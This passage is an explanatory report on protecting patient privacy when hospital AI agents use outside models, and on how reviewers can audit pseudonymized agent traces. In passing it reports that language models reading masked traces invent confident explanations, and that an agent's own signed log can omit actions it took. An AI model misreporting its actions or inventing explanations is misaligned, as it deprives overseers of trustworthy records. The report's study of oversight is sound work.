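Unlike a pseudonym, the noise added to a number should therefore stay the same between sessions. Changing a patient's pseudonym makes the sessions harder to connect, but changing the noise lets the provider estimate the true number by averaging. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* reports a similar result for a method that replaces business figures but preserves their order. When simulated firms used a new secret for each query, an attacker could estimate 25% of their profit margins to within five percentage points after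 one query and 59% after 16. Reusing one secret reduced the attacker's success by 29 percentage points.

#### What the noise costs

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions about financial reports after Preempt added noise to the figures. GPT-4o's median error on the original reports was zero.

| ε | Median error in the answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
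| 2 | 2.4% |

Preempt also divides ε among all the noisy values in a prompt, so each result in a letter with ten laboratory results would get about ten times as much noise as the result in a letter with only one. On eight medical calculations with ε = 0.1, RootGuard's results were off by an average of 7.8%, compared with 20.3% when each value got separate noise. But even a small error can put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. Noise on a methotrexate dose could be dangerous, and Preempt can't remove it from the model's answer because it doesn't store the original dose.

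The guarantee also covers only the values that the detector finds. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave the problem of identifying people from context to future work, so Helen Marsh's occupation and diagnosis would stay in the letter. The released code for money amounts also leaks information, because it picks the range of possible outputs according to the size of the true amount. An output of 2, for example, reveals that the true amount was below 100.

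Other software applies differential privacy to words by replacing them at random with similar ones. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tested one such program, DP-MLM, on the same 53 interviews. With ε = 10 for each word, the agents identified nobody, but none of the information survived. With ε = 140, 59% of the information survived, but the agents identified between 4 and 10 speakers. AURA did better on both counts but, unlike DP-MLM, offers no privacy guarantee.

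### Generalizing before sending

*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) tests whether software can decide by itself how far to generalize. Its system, DR-SL (September 2026), runs mostly on the user's own computer. It finds sensitive values and replaces them with broader ones, such as an age band or a price range. A local model then tries to recover the original values, and answers questions about the task to check that enough information has survived. If the text reveals too much, DR-SL generalizes it further. If no version passes both checks, it sends nothing and refers the case to a person.

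Before DR-SL releases a text, it also deletes any remaining original values and has strong outside models try once more to recover them.

Hu and colleagues used 160 synthetic requests for medical, banking, travel and legal advice. The table compares generalization with simpler methods.

| What the outside model received | Sensitive values recovered | Exact-answer score | Usefulness according to an AI judge |
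|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 77–79% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Generalized values | 0% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Placeholders | 0% | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Random values of the same type | 5–6% | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The exact-answer score understates the value of generalization. It measures whether a model can still answer questions such as how old the patient is. A truthful "35 to 44" may count as wrong, while a random age that happens to be close to the true one counts as right. The AI judge instead rated whether the text would still lead to the same useful advice. Two of the study's co-authors also rated 40 of the requests, without knowing which method had produced each text. They gave the generalized versions an average of 0.49, slightly more than the judge did.

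A high exact-answer score can also come from leaked values. Before DR-SL deleted the leftover values, its texts scored about 0.97, largely because 159 of the 160 still contained original values. The local model had rated 70 of these texts safe, yet outside models recovered 43% to 49% of the sensitive values in them. The local model had answered "unknown" when told to attack a text, but when Hu and colleagues asked it to list the personal details, it listed 99% of those that remained. With that question, DR-SL approved only 8 texts. A hospital that tests its own protection with a local model could easily make the same mistake.

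The final 0% covers only exact values, so it doesn't rule out identifying a person from a combination of broader details. Hu and colleagues found that 12% of the original requests contained combinations of details that fitted fewer than five people in a simulated population, but they didn't repeat this count after generalization.

#### When the sensitive detail is the task

In the first test, every quasi-identifier mattered to the advice. Hu and colleagues then wrote 120 requests in which only some did. DR-SL could send 67.5% of these automatically, including all 30 banking requests but only 14 of the 30 medical ones. A price range is often enough for financial advice, but medical advice about "a disease" is nearly useless.

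Hu and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method. The useful information in the altered text can't exceed the sensitive information the method lets through plus the information the task needs that doesn't depend on sensitive details. The drug check on Helen Marsh's letter needs neither her occupation nor her diagnosis, so the hospital can remove both. The summary for her family doctor needs the diagnosis, so no rewording can hide it without losing information the summary needs.

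DR-SL took about four minutes per request, which would be too slow for an agent that opens dozens of records in one task.

### Keeping the data from the agent

The agent doesn't have to read the letter to do the drug check. A program inside the hospital could take the drug names from Helen Marsh's record, look them up in an interaction database and send the agent only "interaction found: yes". This would protect her identity even if the agent disobeyed an instruction not to identify patients.

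*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes trusted code that releases only narrow kinds of answer, such as a time interval or a choice from a fixed list. This restriction is meant to stop untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, but it also limits how much private information gets through. A sentence explaining the interaction might mention Helen Marsh's illness or her job, while "yes" reveals very little about her.

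The hospital can let the agent pass on a document without reading it by giving the agent an opaque handle, a random reference that only trusted software can open. Unlike a placeholder, which hides one value in a letter the agent reads, a handle can stand for the entire letter. If Dr. Pryce wants the original sent to the family doctor, the agent can pass the handle to the mail system, which attaches the letter.

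*SecureClaw* (2026) proves how strong this protection is. If an agent receives only random handles and harmless labels, it can reach the protected data only by guessing a valid handle. With 128-bit handles, a million guesses against a thousand valid handles would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of success. This guarantee is far stronger than anything rewriting offers, but it no longer covers a value once the trusted software deliberately releases it.

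Several narrow answers can also identify a patient when combined. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to tell a million patients apart, so the hospital has to limit the number and kind of questions as well as the form of the answers.

The biggest drawback is that someone must anticipate every question and write a program to answer it. An agent that reads the letter might notice that Helen Marsh may need advice about contraception, but if it receives only "yes", it can't notice this or anything else in the letter. Its trace also gives a reviewer little to check. The local program could also miss a drug name that appears only in a free-text note and wrongly report that there is no interaction.

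Withholding therefore suits bookings, transfers and checks with a clear answer, but not discharge summaries.

### Protecting the computer instead of the text

When a task needs the full record, a hospital can leave the text intact and control who can access the computer that processes it.

#### Running the model on site

Hokkaido University Hospital's agent already works this way. The model receives every date, dose and diagnosis, and any name that a detector misses stays inside the hospital. But the hospital has to buy and maintain the hardware, and may have to accept a weaker model.

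How much weaker local models are than cloud models depends on the task. In the study by Hu and colleagues, two local models recovered 53% and 56% of the sensitive values from original texts, compared with 78% for a larger cloud model. The wording of the questions, rather than ability, may explain some of that gap, since a local model did far better elsewhere when asked to list details. In Wen and Li's interviews, the downloadable Kimi K3 identified speakers about as often as the best commercial models. A hospital should compare models on its own summaries before accepting or rejecting a local one.

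Local processing also doesn't limit what the agent does with the record. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examines agents, such as OpenClaw, that run on a user's own machine. Every part of such an agent has the agent's full privileges, so a fault in one part, such as the code that loads new skills, can expose everything the agent can reach. A hospital could reduce this risk by running the agent in an isolated environment that contains only Helen Marsh's record and has no open web access.

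#### Secure hardware

A hospital that needs an outside provider's model can ask the provider to run it in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer whose processor keeps the data in memory encrypted, so the provider's staff can't simply read it. The processor also issues a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the hospital checks this statement before sending the letter.

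The hospital still has to trust the chip maker and the software inside the protected area. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier versions of such hardware, for example by measuring how long operations took. The hardware also doesn't protect data that the agent sends to an outside tool.

Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is too slow for an agent that calls a large model dozens of times. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, leading methods take more than 16 minutes to run BERT, a much smaller model, once.

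#### Contracts

The option that least reduces an agent's usefulness is a contract in which the provider promises to delete the hospital's data promptly and not to train models on them. Salesforce chose this approach after masking made its agents less accurate. The argument for it is strongest when missing information could harm a patient, because a summary that omits a drug or confuses two people is a definite danger, while a breach at a careful provider may never happen.

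But a contract can't physically stop data from being kept or leaked. The hospital usually can't check that the provider has deleted a letter, and compensation after a leak won't make Helen Marsh's diagnosis secret again. Anshumaan and colleagues argue, much as *SurrogateShield* does, that users need protection on their own side even when the provider is honest, because of breaches and court orders. Prompt deletion reduces this risk because a thief or a court can't obtain data the provider no longer has, but it doesn't help if an attacker is already reading the data as they arrive.

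A hospital can use different methods for different tasks. It could withhold the letter from the agent for the drug check and the booking, and have a model on site or in secure hardware write the summary. If its only option is an outside provider bound by a contract, it should still replace names and record numbers. This reduces usefulness only slightly when the mediator can restore them, and it limits the harm to Helen Marsh if the provider breaks the contract.

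## Can people still find an agent's errors in pseudonymized logs?

A pseudonymized log can still show that an agent mixed up two people, as long as each person keeps the same pseudonym throughout the run. In one benchmark, programs repaired such errors equally well using pseudonymized or original logs. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can find these errors.

### Three places to hide a name

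A hospital can decide separately whether to hide Helen Marsh's name from the agent, keep it out of the stored trace, or hide it from the reviewer.

The mediator hides her name from the agent, but the hospital can still log its own side of each exchange, including the real booking, and show that log to a reviewer.

An agent that runs on the hospital's own server may instead read the real letter, while the logging software replaces the names before saving the trace. This limits the damage if someone steals the logs.

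The hospital can also store the full trace and show reviewers a masked copy. The original is then available if the copy isn't enough to answer a question.

Her name can therefore be hidden from an outside model provider without making the agent's work harder to check, as long as the trace and the reviewer's copy still show it.

### The wrong patient's kidneys

Suppose the agent runs on the hospital's server and reads real names. Before it writes the summary, it looks up Helen Marsh's kidney tests, because weak kidneys make methotrexate more dangerous. It swaps two digits of her record number and gets the results of another patient, Joan Tilley. Tilley's kidneys are healthy and Marsh's are not. A reviewer could later see any of three versions of the trace:

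| Step | Redacted | Consistent placeholders | Original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize letter for XXXX, no. XXXX | Summarize letter for [PERSON_1], no. [RECORD_1] | Summarize letter for Helen Marsh, no. 4471902 |
| Agent's request | Kidney tests for no. XXXX | Kidney tests for no. [RECORD_2] | Kidney tests for no. 4471920 |
| Reply | XXXX: normal | [PERSON_3]: normal | Joan Tilley: normal |
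| Summary | XXXX has normal kidneys | [PERSON_1] has normal kidneys | Helen Marsh has normal kidneys |

The redacted trace looks like a run without errors. With placeholders, a reviewer can see the mix-up without knowing who either patient is, because the task was about [RECORD_1] and the agent requested [RECORD_2]. With the original values, the reviewer can also see that two swapped digits caused it.

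But a reviewer can use placeholders only to check whether the labels in the trace agree. If a laboratory had filed Joan Tilley's results under Helen Marsh's number, every line would refer to [RECORD_1] and the reviewer would see nothing wrong.

Radiologists face this problem with wrong-patient errors. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* cites at least 67 such errors in 1.7 million examinations at one large academic institution, even though US hospitals have to check two identifiers for every patient. Medical Xpress' *Picture this* (2013) reports an experiment in which ten radiologists read sets of 20 pairs of X-ray images. Each set included two to four pairs whose images came from different patients. The radiologists caught about 13% of these mismatches from the images alone and 64% when they also had photographs of the patients' faces. Godt's *Say cheese*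 describes a later study in which photographs raised the share of mismatches caught from 31% to 77%.

A face helps because it is evidence of identity that doesn't depend on the label. A birth date or an old address in a note can help too. De-identification removes many such details, and Safe Harbor forbids full-face photographs, so a masked trace probably hides some filing errors that a reviewer would catch in the original.

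### Repairing errors from a masked trace

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a masked trace reveals about a customer and whether a program can still use the trace to repair an error. The study uses three workflows that process the records of several invented customers. One converts records between file formats, one reconciles customers' totals, and one adds up transactions for a report. In the main study, the workflows were run by scripts rather than by a language model.

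Xu and colleagues then introduced seven kinds of fault:

- wrong settings in the code that reads or writes data
- outdated references
- incomplete reading of the source
- the wrong way of writing the output
- changed values
- another customer's records in place of the right ones
- several customers' records mixed together

The last two are ownership errors, like the mix-up between Marsh and Tilley. Of the test's 240 runs, 210 were faulty, and 60 of those contained ownership errors.

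For each run, trusted software prepared masked copies of the trace. A diagnostic program read one copy and a list of permitted repairs, then chose a repair or did nothing. Other software applied the repair to a copy of the data, ran the workflow again and checked the output. Separately, a simulated attacker received the same masked trace and a list of 32 customers, and tried to identify whose records the workflow was supposed to process.

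In one case, customer A's output should have contained 64 records but contained 16 of customer B's. With the original trace, the program detected that the request and the records had different owners, and its repair produced the right 64 records. Pattern-based redaction, which searches for strings such as e-mail addresses, covered both identities with the same kind of mark. The program couldn't determine whether they matched, so it did nothing. The redaction also left customer A's e-mail address in a notification, in an encoded form that the attacker could decode.

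#### Stating the match without the names

Two kinds of masking avoided this failure. Pseudonyms that stayed the same throughout a run gave A and B different stand-ins, so the program could compare them. The software also replaced the encoded forms of each identity.

The alternative was a comparison fact, which describes how two values relate without giving the values. The trusted software compares them and reports, for example, that none of the rows belong to the requested customer. Other facts covered how many owners the rows had, or whether the total had grown or shrunk between two steps. In Helen Marsh's trace, the equivalent would be "these kidney tests do not belong to the patient in the task".

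| What the program received | Faulty runs that ended correctly (of 210) | Runs where the attacker singled out the customer (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 210 | 65 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 |
| Identity fields deleted | 140 | 221 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 |
| Counts and settings only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms consistent within a run | 210 | 0 |

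After pattern-based redaction, the program detected none of the 60 ownership errors. The count of 140 successes slightly overstates how well the method works, because 20 of the 210 faults left the output correct and needed no repair.

The original trace's result was 65 even though it exposed the right customer in every run, because it often exposed other customers as well and the attacker's scores then tied. Redaction removed many of the competing names and left traces of the right one, so the 65 doesn't mean that the original trace protected customers better. Presidio preserved more evidence for repairs partly because it missed identifiers, which also helped the attacker.

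The zeros for pseudonyms and comparison facts are weaker evidence of privacy than they look, because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonymization software for the same formats that their attacker searched. The test did not cover nicknames or descriptions such as "the harbor pilot".

#### A second program

The comparison facts suited the diagnostic program unusually well because Xu and colleagues had designed both around the same kinds of fault. They therefore wrote a second program that worked differently and tested it on 42 new faulty runs. It succeeded on all 42 with either the original traces or pseudonyms, on 39 with comparison facts, and on 28 with pattern-based redaction.

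In two of the three failures with comparison facts, the facts omitted the character that separates columns in a file, a setting the program needed. In the third, the facts correctly showed that the records belonged to the wrong customer, but they also included the changed total, which differed only because another customer's transactions were in the file. The program looked for repairs that accounted for both observations, found two that were equally good and selected neither.

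Pseudonyms have the advantage of letting a reviewer make comparisons that nobody anticipated. Comparison facts reveal less private information, but someone has to decide in advance which questions a reviewer will ask. For example, a fact about whose kidney tests the agent read would reveal the mix-up with Joan Tilley, but not that the agent had read last year's results instead of this year's.

#### Counting rows

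Neither method hid how many rows each customer had. An attacker who already knew these counts singled out the requested customer in 97 of 240 runs with each of the 15 kinds of masking Xu and colleagues used. A hospital trace has similar clues. If someone knows Helen Marsh has had 412 laboratory tests, a line that reads "412 results found" could identify her.

Removing seven counters from the comparison facts stopped the attack, and the first program still repaired every fault. Xu and colleagues didn't test the second program without those counters. A reviewer might also need them, since an unexpected number of results is often the first sign that a search went wrong.

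The pseudonymized traces were also easier to link to each other in one of the three workflows, even though the stand-ins changed with every run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an attacker scored 0.96 at recognizing traces with the same customer and input data, versus 0.66 for comparison facts.

#### A trace written by a language model

In a smaller check, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, run the workflows 144 times. The first diagnostic program found all 36 ownership errors when it had comparison facts and none after either kind of redaction. With the identity fields deleted, the model's explanations, tool calls and tool replies together still exposed the customer in 127 runs. A hospital that masks only its database fields would leave patients exposed in the same way.

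Comparison facts helped much less when another language model had to name the type of fault. With them, the model was right in 30 of 144 runs, compared with 26 when it had only counts and settings, a difference that could easily be chance. The strong results therefore apply to programs with precise rules and don't show what a doctor or nurse would notice.

### What does a reviewer need to see?

The trace often contains evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Masking can delete this evidence before a reviewer can use it.

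Showing the reviewer only the final answer would protect privacy better, but it would make many errors impossible to find. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in correct runs of medical agents, including 60 where the agent used another patient's record number. Half of those 60 left the final answer unchanged. Six language models then judged the runs. The table covers all planted errors that didn't change the final answer. Its second column shows how much more often the models flagged a faulty run than the correct run it came from.

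| What the models saw | Extra flags for faulty runs | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Answer and tool calls | 46 points | 39% |
| Answer, tool calls and the record system's replies | 81 points | 7% |

The replies contain most of the patient's data, but a hospital can't simply drop them from the trace, because they made the biggest difference to false alarms. The test patients were already de-identified, though, and had record numbers that the models could compare, so the judges didn't need real identities.

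#### Finding the cause

A reviewer also has to find where an error began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five language models on 216 faulty traces and 96 correct ones. In each faulty run, one component of the agent system chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and the damage appeared only several steps later. With the full trace, the models found the step where the error began in 34% to 97% of faulty runs. When Zhu and Pu replaced all the content with the same mark, the models still noticed most failures but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time.

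Covering only the chosen reference reduced every model's success to zero. That reference serves the same purpose as a record number in Helen Marsh's trace. A consistent placeholder would probably preserve the clue, but Zhu and Pu tested only blanks.

Partial masking can also lead language models to make confident mistakes. Zhu and Pu made pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, so the only right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the traces contained very little, none of the models named an origin. When they contained more detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time, GPT-5.5 did so 88% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 13% of the time. A reviewer who uses a language model to read masked traces can expect some invented explanations.

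Some questions can be answered without personal details. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each passage of a transcript. Removing names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers barely affected the method's accuracy.

#### Checking ownership before the agent acts

Software with access to the real values can make some comparisons during the run, before anyone reads the trace. In a simulated hospital described in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), an agent recording who had been told about a CT scan's findings tried to include a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from another examination, and the agent then removed the entry.

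A similar rule could have blocked the request for Joan Tilley's tests, because her number was not the one in the task. Duke prevents most such errors by limiting each of Scout's tasks to one patient's record.

These checks leave many other errors in place. Across six agents, the 11 rules in the radiology study reduced the share of runs with a serious error only from 19.4% to 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Reviewers are still needed to catch errors that no rule anticipates.

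### How well do people read traces?

People miss many errors even when nothing is masked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), employees of a large technology company checked a web-browsing agent's work. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants.

One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

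In the second study, participants checked finished tasks using different summaries of the trace. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process had looked reasonable.

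The third study tested an improved display that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary trace, but the study had too few people for that difference to be meaningful. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

Redaction could make this false confidence worse. In the redacted version of Helen Marsh's trace, every step looks reasonable because the reviewer can't see that the tests belong to someone else. A reviewer with only a masked trace also can't open Helen Marsh's chart, whereas participants in the browser study could open the original web pages.

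Some judgments are hard to make from any trace, pseudonymized or not. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that annotators agreed only weakly on whether an agent had really verified its work, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Everyday reviewers may also read less carefully than study participants. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

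#### Prosecutors who read masked reports

People make serious decisions from masked documents. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports without names or mentions of race. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe bc2, their software for masking these reports. It gives each person the same placeholder, such as [Victim 3], throughout a case, even across several documents. Prosecutors' offices used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

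This shows that masked reports are practical to work with, but it doesn't show that prosecutors notice as many problems in them as in unmasked ones. Walia and colleagues tested how completely bc2 removed the details, but didn't test how well people understood the remaining text.

In *Blind Justice*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a prosecutor records a preliminary decision from the masked report, then reads the full file and has to explain any change. Hospital reviewers could do the same with a sample of traces, and the changes in their decisions would show which errors the masking had hidden.

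A controlled experiment would be better still. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes one in which all participants look for the same planted errors in a research paper, but only some have an AI assistant. Researchers could likewise show three groups of clinicians the same faulty runs, with sensitive values redacted for one group, replaced with consistent stand-ins for another, and left unchanged for the third.

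Such tests have long been lacking. *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection* (2007) notes that researchers had built many tools to anonymize computer logs but had hardly studied how this affected the logs' usefulness. That study, too, used a program rather than people to read the logs.

### Judging the agent by what it saw

A reviewer with the original record may have information the agent didn't. Suppose the agent's summary doesn't mention contraception because the mediator hid Helen Marsh's age and sex. The reviewer sees a 37-year-old woman taking methotrexate and concludes that the agent was careless. The hospital might then replace the model, when it should have sent the agent her sex and an age band.

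A reviewer who sees less than the agent may make the opposite mistake and judge the agent too leniently. In the mix-up over kidney tests, the agent read the name "Joan Tilley" in the reply and carried on. The name was a clear warning, but a reviewer with the redacted trace can't see that the agent ignored it.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, sensibly has its human reviewers judge each action by the information and instructions the agent had at that moment, and answer "Unsure" if they can't answer a question from the record. Two reviewers agreed on all 60 answers about ten conversations, but both were study co-authors and could read the conversations in full.

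A hospital that follows this rule has to save the text exactly as the model received it, even if it also keeps the original. Reviewers can use the model's version to judge whether a decision was sensible given that text, but they need the original to check whether it was right for the patient, because a sensible decision can still do harm.

### Was it the agent or the masking?

The masking software makes mistakes of its own, and these can look like the agent's. Suppose the agent works behind a mediator, and the record system's log shows a request for Joan Tilley's tests during Helen Marsh's task. There are two possible explanations:

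| What the agent wrote | What the mediator sent | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney tests for [RECORD_2] | Kidney tests for 4471920 | The agent chose the wrong patient |
| Kidney tests for [RECORD_1] | Kidney tests for 4471920 | The mapping table had the wrong number |

A reviewer who has only the record system's log can't tell whether the agent or the mediator made the error, and will probably blame the agent. A reviewer who has only the pseudonymized trace would miss the mediator's error, because the agent asked for the right patient. The hospital therefore has to log both sides of the mediator. A comparison fact, which records whether the number sent was the one in the letter, can connect the two logs without revealing the numbers.

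Inconsistent placeholders also mislead reviewers. If the mediator gives Helen Marsh two record placeholders, a correct run looks like a mix-up between patients. If it gives two patients called Marsh the same placeholder, reviewers can't see a real mix-up between them in the trace.

Masking after the run can also mislead a reviewer. If the logging software hides "once a week" by mistake, the methotrexate instructions seem to leave out how often to take the drug, a dangerous omission that wasn't in the original summary. Software can make similar mistakes with police reports. Walia and colleagues mention "Will", which can be a name or a verb, and "black", which can describe a person or a car.

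Without the original text, reviewers may be unable to tell whether a value was masked by mistake. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) studied transcripts in which software could mistake ordinary numbers for personal data. The researchers had no access to the unmasked text, so they had to judge from context whether each hidden value was personal, and they could answer "Uncertain".

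Automatically comparing the output with the original can catch some damage. bc2 rejects its output and tries again if more than about 10% of the characters have changed, not counting the expected placeholders. This should catch a model that rewrites the whole report, but it would miss one altered dose in a long letter.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the same confusion with other software around an agent. In part of one benchmark, that software, rather than an agent, produced the final answer in almost half of the runs. The paper recommends reporting such runs separately from the agent's errors. A hospital could do the same for errors that began in the mediator.

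If the logs don't show the cause, the hospital can repeat the task in an isolated copy of its systems, with and without masking. It needs to run each version several times, because a model may act differently each time. If the error keeps appearing with masking and never without it, the masking is the likely cause. Even then, the mediator's code may have worked as intended and hidden a fact that the agent needed.

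## Who may see the real identities, and what does the law require?

A reviewer can check many of an agent's decisions without learning who the patient is. Some checks require a name, but usually only one person needs it, for one patient and for a short time. A hospital can therefore keep real identities out of most reviews, provided it keeps the mapping table and controls who may use it. European and US privacy law both allow this. The EU's AI Act adds duties on logs and human oversight, but these don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

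### Which checks work with stand-ins?

Suppose a reviewer has the trace of Helen Marsh's discharge, with consistent stand-ins and every date shifted by the same number of days.

| Question | Are stand-ins enough? | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open only the record named in the task? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did a doctor approve the e-mail before the agent sent it? | Yes | Nothing |
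| Is the visit two weeks after discharge? | Yes | Nothing |
| Does the dose in the summary match the chart? | No | The chart, with the same stand-ins |
| Did the laboratory file the results under the right patient? | No | Real identifying details |
| Whom should the hospital warn about a dangerous error? | No | A name and a phone number |
| Does the agent treat women and men equally? | No | Each patient's sex, but no names |

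Stand-ins are enough when the trace contains every fact the reviewer has to compare. The dose check requires a document from outside the trace, but the reviewer still doesn't need a name. Software can find Helen Marsh's record number in the mapping table, fetch her chart, replace the identifying details with the same stand-ins and show the reviewer what [PERSON_1] takes.

Someone has to know a patient's name to warn her, but it doesn't have to be the reviewer. Suppose the dose errors that Duke's clinicians caught in April 2026 had reached 40 patients' charts. A reviewer could list the patients' pseudonyms without seeing their names, and a records officer could then look up the names and alert the patients' doctors without reading the traces.

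### Testing for unequal treatment

Hiding a patient's sex from an agent doesn't stop it from treating women and men differently, because other details in the record vary with sex. Jiang and colleagues' model could almost always infer sex from de-identified notes, but an agent can treat women and men differently without inferring their sex. Suppose 200 patients all need an early follow-up visit, but the agent gives one only to those who have never missed an appointment. Suppose also that the women have missed more appointments because more of them look after small children.

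| Patients | Missed an earlier appointment | Offered an early visit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 40 | 60 |
| 100 men | 20 | 80 |
| All 200 | 60 | 140 |

The agent offered an early visit to 80% of the men and 60% of the women, even though it didn't know anyone's sex. If the hospital also deletes sex from its logs, it can calculate only the last row, which doesn't show this difference. The bias would remain, but the hospital could no longer detect it.

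The hospital could give the agent the same letter twice and change only the patient's sex. This test is easy to run and needs no real patients, but it would miss the gap here because both letters would give the same number of missed appointments. To find the gap, the hospital has to compare decisions made about real patients.

It can do this without names. The hospital stores each patient's sex and ethnicity in a separate file under a pseudonym. Software then joins that file to the agent's decisions and gives the tester only totals, like those in the table. The software should withhold totals for very small groups, because those totals could reveal what happened to one person.

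Results for small groups are also unreliable. A gap between 60% and 80% would rarely arise by chance among 200 patients, but it easily could among 20. A hospital that treats few patients from a particular ethnic group may have to collect decisions for a year or more before it can tell whether the agent treats them fairly, so it can't delete the link between decisions and ethnicity after each run.

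### What must an audit record contain?

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that an auditor must be able to establish five things about an agent's action:

- what the agent did, including the details of each tool call
- the context, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals
- whether the action complied with a stated policy
- who or what was responsible, from the user through the agent to the tool
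- whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed

One missing field can make a policy impossible to check. If the hospital allows the agent to e-mail a summary only to the patient's own family doctor, but the log leaves out recipients, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, whatever else it contains. Redacting the recipient has the same effect. A consistent placeholder should usually avoid the problem, although Nian and colleagues prove their result only for missing fields.

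Keeping such records doesn't have to slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues cite a program they built that checks each tool call against the rules and signs a record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

#### Checking a claim about many actions

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the method from single actions to general claims, such as "a person approves every external email". To make a claim checkable, an organization has to fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence. A hospital could apply them to the claim that nobody on its staff looks up a patient's name without permission:

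| What to fix | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 2 of the lookup policy: each lookup needs prior approval that names the requester, the stand-in and the reason |
| Actions and period | Every lookup by a member of staff in March 2026 |
| Records and who writes them | A list of lookups, written by the mapping-table system, and a list of approvals, written by the privacy office |
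| Decision rule | One lookup without approval disproves the claim, and only a complete match supports it |

A single lookup with no listed approval disproves such a claim if the list of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the hospital also has to show that no lookup is missing from its list of lookups.

Digital signatures can't show this, because they protect only the entries that someone wrote. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three e-mails, but the mail server delivered four. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A log kept by the agent's own software, with each entry cryptographically tied to the one before, revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The hospital should therefore have a separate team keep a second count of lookups, on a system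 the mapping table's administrators can't change.

An approval also has to specify what it covers. In another of Zhao's examples, a user clicks in the agent's chat window to confirm an e-mail, but the firm's permission server has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the click doesn't satisfy the firm's policy. Similarly, permission to look up [PERSON_1] shouldn't let a reviewer look up [PERSON_3].

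#### Where privacy is missing

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for even fuller records. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that include the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Such a log of Helen Marsh's discharge would contain nearly everything the agent read about her and anything it guessed.

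None of these works explains how to keep full records while protecting privacy. Bengio and colleagues repeat a warning from Google that logs can contain sensitive information and need their own protection, but their principle on auditability doesn't cover which personal details to mask or when to delete them. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on designing audit records. They suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but say they haven't established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. Zhao doesn't analyze privacy, but advises that the second, independent record hold only the fields needed to decide the claim.

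### Who controls the mapping table?

The mediator needs the mapping table while the agent is working. When the run ends, the hospital can move the table to a separate system that neither the agent nor the people who read traces can search. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, similarly separated identities from comments when it consulted a bank's former shareholders and creditors. According to A&O Shearman's *EU General Court annuls EDPS decision*, only a few employees could open the registration details, and the SRB stored the comments elsewhere under random 33-digit codes.

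A hospital could divide access like this:

| Role | What the person can see | What the person can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Pseudonymized traces | The mapping table |
| Records officer | Names, for approved requests | Traces |
| Treating doctor | Full charts of the doctor's own patients | Other patients' charts |
| Bias tester | Totals by sex and ethnicity | Individual patients |
| Auditor | The log of lookups, with stand-ins | Names |

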